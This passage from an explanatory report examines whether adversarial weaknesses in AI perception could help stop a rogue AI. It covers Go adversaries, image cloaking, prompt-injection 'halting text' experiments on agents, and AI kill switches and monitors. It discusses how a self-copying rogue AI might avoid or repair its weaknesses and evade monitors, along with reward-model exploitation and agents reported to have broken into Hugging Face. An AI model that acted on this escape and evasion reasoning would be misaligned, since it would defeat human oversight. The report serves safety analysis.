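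|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | Only the model its makers had prepared it on | All the other models tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Its target model (100% errors) and several other standard ones | MagFace (March 2021) and a model based on CLIP (January 2021) |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard models, including MagFace | The model based on CLIP |

Fawkes 1.0 was already out of date when it was released, because MagFace had appeared a month earlier. The failure against CLIP is less conclusive in practice, because the researchers had adapted CLIP to faces themselves and knew of no recognition system that used it.

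Updating Fawkes did not restore the protection. The model that the new version was designed to fool made errors 100% of the time when a user had altered all their pictures with that version. It made errors only 6% of the time when the user had altered half with the old version and half with the new one, because the old pictures were enough to identify the user. Even one unaltered picture online greatly weakened the protection, and most people had posted some before these tools existed. Faces change slowly, so a company can use such pictures for many years.

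A company can overcome this protection without waiting for a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the public tools on other people's photographs and trained a model on the altered photographs. Its error rate was no higher for protected users than for anyone else. They also trained a detector that found 99.8% of altered photographs and was right about 99.8% of those it flagged, so using the tool could draw attention to a user.

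In a separate experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to fool several leading image classifiers from 2015, then tested the photographs on later classifiers. The alterations worked well on models from about the same time but hardly at all on much newer ones. CLIP is still vulnerable to attacks designed for it, as the researchers point out, but a Fawkes user can't update a picture that someone else has already saved.

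### The advantage of moving last

Someone who publishes an altered picture must choose the alteration before publishing, but a company or forger can save the picture and choose a model later. The alteration must therefore work against every future model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no arms race is possible, because only one side can respond.

The order of events can also favour the person who wants to deceive the machine. People who alter their appearance when a camera films them can choose a disguise to suit the recognition system already in place. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this reverses the advantage. Attackers in the tests on commercial models and cars are usually in the same position.

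CAPTCHA providers can give every new visitor a different test, which helps to explain why distorted text lasted so long. Programs beat individual designs much sooner, but sixteen years passed between the first CAPTCHA and a Google system that read distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. The first program to solve most picture grids appeared only about two years after they were introduced.

However, being able to update a defence is not always enough to preserve it. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study of a solver that combined a fast, specialised detector with a slower image-and-language model. A simulated CAPTCHA provider altered its pictures to fool the detector, whose accuracy fell to 0%. The image-and-language model still read the pictures correctly, and the solver used its answers to retrain the detector. The provider changed the alterations every month for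 a simulated year, and the solver recovered every time. Answers that were only about 70% accurate worked as well for retraining as perfect ones.

The provider in this simulation attacked only the detector. The solver's strength was that it also used an image-and-language model, which did not share the detector's blind spot. Nie and colleagues' tests on commercial models show that altered pictures can fool image-and-language models too, so a provider that targeted both parts might have done better.

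Attackers can also test their methods more easily than defenders can check that a protection still works. Someone who runs a program on a CAPTCHA sees at once whether it passed. A forger can run Glaze on any picture and see what defeats it, even though its developers have not published the code. But artists who use Glaze and people who use Fawkes cannot see the models that others train on their pictures, so they do not find out when the protection stops working. Altering pictures with a different secret for each user might make testing harder, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider the design of such an alteration an open problem, and a company could still wait for a better model.

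The dates in these histories are only a rough guide to how long each protection worked. Spammers and forgers do not publish their successes, so someone may have defeated a protection before the first paper about it. A protection can also stay useful for years after its first defeat if few opponents bother to defeat it. Nobody has counted how many forgers got past Glaze, or how many copied another artist instead.

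In all these cases, people adapted the software. They noticed that a model was failing, chose a better one or collected new training data, and tried again. Even the CAPTCHA solver that retrained its own detector used a process its designers had built for that purpose. An AI system acting alone would first have to detect that it was misreading something. It would then need a more reliable source to learn from, and some way to retrain itself or switch to another model.

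## Whether perceptual weaknesses could serve as a last-line safeguard

Nobody appears to have argued in full that people could rely on perceptual weaknesses to stop a dangerous AI system, but parts of the argument exist.

The closest statement of the idea is about reasoning rather than perception. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes that even a superintelligent system may have stable weaknesses that make it decide badly in rare situations. One example is an agent that follows a well-known decision theory and keeps playing a game that it always loses because its opponent can predict its choices. The paper suggests that some of these weaknesses could help contain such a system, and that developers might build them in on purpose.

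Two other groups have experimented with using language models' weaknesses against them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a program called Mantis that detects a cyberattack by an AI agent and inserts text into the replies the agent receives, leading it to disrupt its own attack. Mantis was more than 95% effective in their tests. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page could halt an agent during a harmful task. Both methods rely on the agent obeying text rather than misreading it, so they are only indirectly relevant to perception.

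### The full argument

A complete version of the argument needs six premises:

- Some weakness survives in highly capable systems.
- The defenders know of one that works on the system they face.
- It works the first time they use it.
- The system cannot repair or avoid it.
- The danger passes through the system's perception.
- Relying on the weakness costs less than it saves.

The first five conditions must all hold for the safeguard to work. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the safeguard would have about a 33% chance of working. At 60% each, the chance would be about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the odds fall even when every condition looks likely to hold.

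### Whether weaknesses survive: the case of Go

The best evidence that very capable systems can keep simple weaknesses comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

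They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often sees the danger only one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helped, but not enough:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
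|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on good home hardware. The adversary, by contrast, loses to amateurs.

People can copy the method. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on their team, was the first to do so. Pelrine learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since beaten several more leading programs in the same way.

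*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to the program's training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

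| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks added to training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attacks added to training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first row are variations on the ring attack. The 91% came from a new trick, in which the program gives away two stones for no reason and cannot legally take back what it needs. The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. The 42% came from a different adversary that took about five times as much computing to train. But no defence made the program as hard to fool as a person. KataGo's developer, David Wu, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*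 that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because an attacker can only make legal moves, the programs train against an opponent from the start, and their average play is far above human level. If simple weaknesses survive there, they may well survive in systems that deal with the open world.

KataGo is an imperfect comparison, however. It receives an exact record of the board, so it misjudges positions that it perceives correctly. It was also frozen, so it could not learn from a defeat, become suspicious or decline to play, and its attackers could practise against a copy for as long as they liked. A dangerous AI system might be able to do all three, and its opponents might not get unlimited practice against a copy. KataGo also knows only Go, whereas a more general system might have learned concepts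 closer to a person's.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that took part in both studies, estimated in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that there was a 20% chance developers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance they never would. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective guesses from early 2023. The essay cites cryptography as a reason for hope, since codebreakers had the advantage over code makers for a long time before modern ciphers reversed it.

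More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that human experts and automated attacks still consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, though developers have made this take much more effort. That finding concerns rules about harmful requests, not vision, but together with the tests on altered pictures, it makes the survival of some weakness the best supported of the six premises.

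### Finding a weakness that fits

Knowing that a system must have a weakness is not much use without knowing what the weakness is. KataGo came out in 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before they did.

Defenders would have the best chance if a system escaped from a developer who still had a copy. They could then attack the copy as freely as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics chip, but such work can be split across many chips. If the system had spread by copying itself, all the copies might have the same flaw.

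This safeguard fails if nobody knows which system is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by AI agents. Participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they made it a high priority to identify the attacker quickly. A defender who plans to exploit one model's blind spot must identify the attacker even more precisely, down to the model and perhaps the version, and the system may also have changed since it escaped.

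Preparing a weakness years ahead is even less promising. According to FAR.AI's essay, the AI systems of 2040 will very plausibly be vulnerable to new attacks, but it would be surprising if attacks from the 2020s still worked on them. If so, a defender with an outdated list of weaknesses would gain little from the fact that AI systems still have some.

### Success on the first attempt

Most of the high success rates in the Go studies come from adversaries that had practised against the program they faced. Without practice, they did far worse:

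- The ring adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.
- It won 2.5% against the vision transformer at 512 search steps. After further training, a version of it won 78%, even though the defender searched much more.

A 2.5% win rate is remarkable for such a weak player, but it is too low to rely on in an emergency. Pelrine did better against Leela Zero, winning frequently after a few games of trial and error. A person who understands why an attack works can adapt it faster than a program that has only learned the moves, but still needs the chance to lose a few times first. In tests on commercial models, altered images often changed how a model interpreted them, but rarely caused a specific intended error in a model they weren't designed for.

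Lee and colleagues give the most direct evidence on using a weakness to stop a system. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data or looking for flaws in a website. The researchers showed each agent the halting text on the second page it visited and counted how often it stopped at once, excluding cases in which it had already refused on its own.

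The best method stopped one kind of agent based on Grok 4.3 in 98% of cases, but averaged 47% across thirteen combinations of model and agent type. When the agent's operator had told it in advance to ignore such messages, the average fell to 16%. The choice of model mattered just as much, with the rate across four methods averaging 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. A defender who had tested only on the Grok agent would have greatly overestimated the method's reliability. These figures are also optimistic, because a real agent might never open the page containing the text.

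If many copies are running, a high success rate on each may still not be enough. If each of 100 copies has an independent 97% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all of them is about 5%. Identical copies would tend to respond the same way, which improves the odds, but they would not all be seeing the same thing at the same time.

### Repair and avoidance

After Wang and colleagues reported the ring attack, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions of that kind. Within about five months, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. The researchers had to train the adversary further, using more than half as much computing again as the original training, to bring its win rate back up to 47% against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move.

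Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage overall because they can always find new attacks. They also conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing than finding one. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defender. Someone relying on a single prepared weakness in an emergency would be making a fixed attack, and would have the attackers' advantage only if they could keep studying the system and finding new weaknesses while the emergency lasted.

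A system might fail to repair itself because it doesn't detect the problem. KataGo's confidence stayed high until almost the last moment, and with CAPTCHAs and image protection, people found the errors and retrained the software. A model that cannot change its own parameters and has no computing power for training could not repair itself even if it did detect the problem.

This is the best reason to expect a weakness to last through an emergency, but it applies least to the systems people would most want to stop. An AI that can copy itself across the world's computers can probably also find a way to retrain itself. It may not need to retrain, because avoiding a weakness is easier than repairing it. It could check one sensor against another, pass the image to a different model, or stay away from places where its copies have failed. If the weakness had been published, the AI might also have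 learned about it during training.

### Dangers that do not depend on sight or hearing

Drones and robots have to see their targets or surroundings, so perceptual errors can hinder them. But an AI system that breaks into computers, moves money or writes persuasive messages may never need to look at an image. The participants in the RAND exercise faced a cyberattack, which an altered road sign would not have stopped.

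The experiments with planted text show that defenders can sometimes influence a purely digital system through text that it perceives correctly. Whether such text keeps working depends on how developers train models to treat instructions from strangers. Developers have good reason to train models to ignore these instructions, because criminals use the same method to hijack agents.

Even when the danger depends on what a system perceives, a perceptual error may not make the system safer. The umbrella that fooled camera-guided drones in the *FlyTrap* study drew them towards the person holding it, and some crashed. A weapon that fails to recognise one target may choose another. Stopping a machine safely requires a specific error, which is harder to cause than just any error.

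### The cost: weak overseers

FAR.AI's essay makes the strongest case against welcoming these weaknesses. Developers increasingly use one AI system to train or check another. For example, a reward model scores another model's answers in place of a human judge, and that model learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model has a blind spot, training will push the model being trained towards exploiting it, even if nobody intends this. This has already happened on a small scale, with reward models giving high scores to gibberish.

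The essay rates several methods of keeping AI systems safe by how likely the supervised system is to exploit its helper. It rates the risk as high when the helper's judgement is the training signal, and low to medium when the helper only inspects a finished system. Even then, developers who adjust a failed system and test it again give it more chances to find something the helper misses.

FAR.AI is less worried about a weakness in the main system. If that system has good aims, it isn't necessarily dangerous just because it can be exploited, and it might be able to improve itself until it is robust. But FAR.AI also says in the essay that even superintelligent systems might never become robust. In that case, they might constantly exploit one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree not to attack.

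If every AI system has exploitable perceptual weaknesses, a dangerous one would have them too, as the safeguard requires. But so would the systems guarding against it, which undermines the safeguard's purpose, and a highly capable AI is likely to be better than people at finding these weaknesses. In the Go studies, a weak attacker could beat a much stronger program, so a strong attacker should find it even easier to beat a weak overseer.

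A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $q_0$ be the chance of an emergency if developers repair a weakness wherever they can, $q_1$ the chance if they leave it in place, and $p$ the chance that exploiting it ends the emergency. Assume that every emergency ends in disaster otherwise. Leaving the weakness in place reduces the overall risk only if

$$q_1(1-p) < q_0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{q_1}{q_0} < \frac{1}{1-p}$$

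If the safeguard would work 20% of the time, leaving the weakness in place is justified only if it raises the chance of an emergency by no more than a quarter. If the safeguard would work 5% of the time, the limit is about 5%. This calculation leaves out ordinary harms such as car crashes and crime, which are further reasons to repair the weakness.

Developers could in principle make overseers robust and leave the main system vulnerable, but the two are often built in similar ways and may share blind spots, so it would be hard to repair one without learning how to repair the other. Casper's suggestion of deliberately building a weakness into the main system avoids some of this difficulty, because the overseers would not have that weakness. But anyone who discovered it could use it, including criminals and other AI systems, and it would have to survive all of the system's later training.

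The objection applies less to people who only plan to use whatever weaknesses remain. Nobody yet knows how to remove them all, so recording one that already exists adds little risk. The plan would do harm if developers, hoping for a fallback, repaired fewer weaknesses or took less care to prevent the emergency.

Using the weakness also affects harmless systems. In KILLBENCH, harmless agents based on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of their tasks on ordinary pages. They completed 22% when the page contained the most selective of the effective halting texts, and less than 1% with another text. Widespread use of such a method would disrupt much legitimate work, and altered signs or false sensor signals could endanger people whose cars have the same weakness.

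### Publishing a weakness or hiding it

A weakness is more reliable when many people have tested it, but it won't last as long when more people know about it. Wang and colleagues gave game records to KataGo's developer for use in training, which was the responsible choice for a Go program but is also why their original attack stopped working. After the later study found new attacks, the developer added some of those to the training too. A published weakness may also enter the training data of future AI systems, which could then learn to recognise it.

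Secrecy avoids this but leaves the defenders unsure whether the weakness still works. A developer might unknowingly remove it in a routine update. To find out, the defenders would have to test every new version, and each test on a company's servers could leave a record that reveals the method. They would also go without criticism from outside researchers, who have often shown that impressive results depended on a lenient test or an unusual target.

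Someone else may discover a weakness that is kept secret as a safeguard. FAR.AI's essay warns against relying on obscurity to protect overseers, because human researchers have often attacked systems they knew little about and a superintelligent system might be more creative. The same reasoning applies to a hidden safeguard. Nobody found KataGo's weaknesses for years, which shows that a secret can last, but nobody was looking for them systematically, and methods for doing so are now public.

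As a compromise, the developer and a government agency could keep the weakness secret and test it on private copies of the system. This would remove some of the uncertainty, but it would create a conflict for the developer, who would knowingly leave customers exposed to a flaw. The arrangement could also be illegal. The University of Edinburgh points out that the European Union's AI Act requires systems in high-risk uses to be resilient against adversarial attack. The developer of a car or a medical system would therefore find it hard to defend keeping a known flaw for emergencies.

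### Other emergency measures

Most other measures try to take away something the AI needs, such as electricity, computing power or access to accounts, so they do not depend on the system making a mistake. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to use quickly, worldwide and without other countries' help against an AI that threatened humanity.

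The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to strongly affect a tenth of the Earth's land. Buildings might shield many computers, and the loss of electricity could hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

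A second option is to shut down the internet. This would be difficult because many organisations and countries control parts of it, and traffic can take other routes when some connections fail. A shutdown could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but it would not remove them. It would also interrupt services people depend on, including those they would need for their response.

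The third is to release other AI tools, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A tool restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and a less restricted one could itself become a threat. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not offer an effective solution, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. Participants in the RAND exercise also thought that current capabilities were insufficient, and many said that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so widely.

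Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and these are closer to what companies are now building. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described several. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company introduced the procedure after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and says the current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. A Salesforce product blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. A 2024 proposal would go further by making advanced chips stop working without a valid licence, but the countries with access to such chips would have to agree on it.

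These measures work only if somebody notices the danger in time, and the monitors are AI systems with blind spots of their own. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. FAR.AI warned about this kind of weak overseer in its essay, and making the monitoring more robust would strengthen a safeguard that companies already use.

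Exploiting a perceptual weakness has some advantages over these measures. It needs no access to the machine's hardware or help from its owner, and it could harm bystanders much less than an internet shutdown would. Its most plausible use is local, for instance against a single drone or robot whose model the defenders know and have tested recently. Defenders would need a different measure against an AI that has spread across many computers, because deceiving one camera would not stop the other copies.
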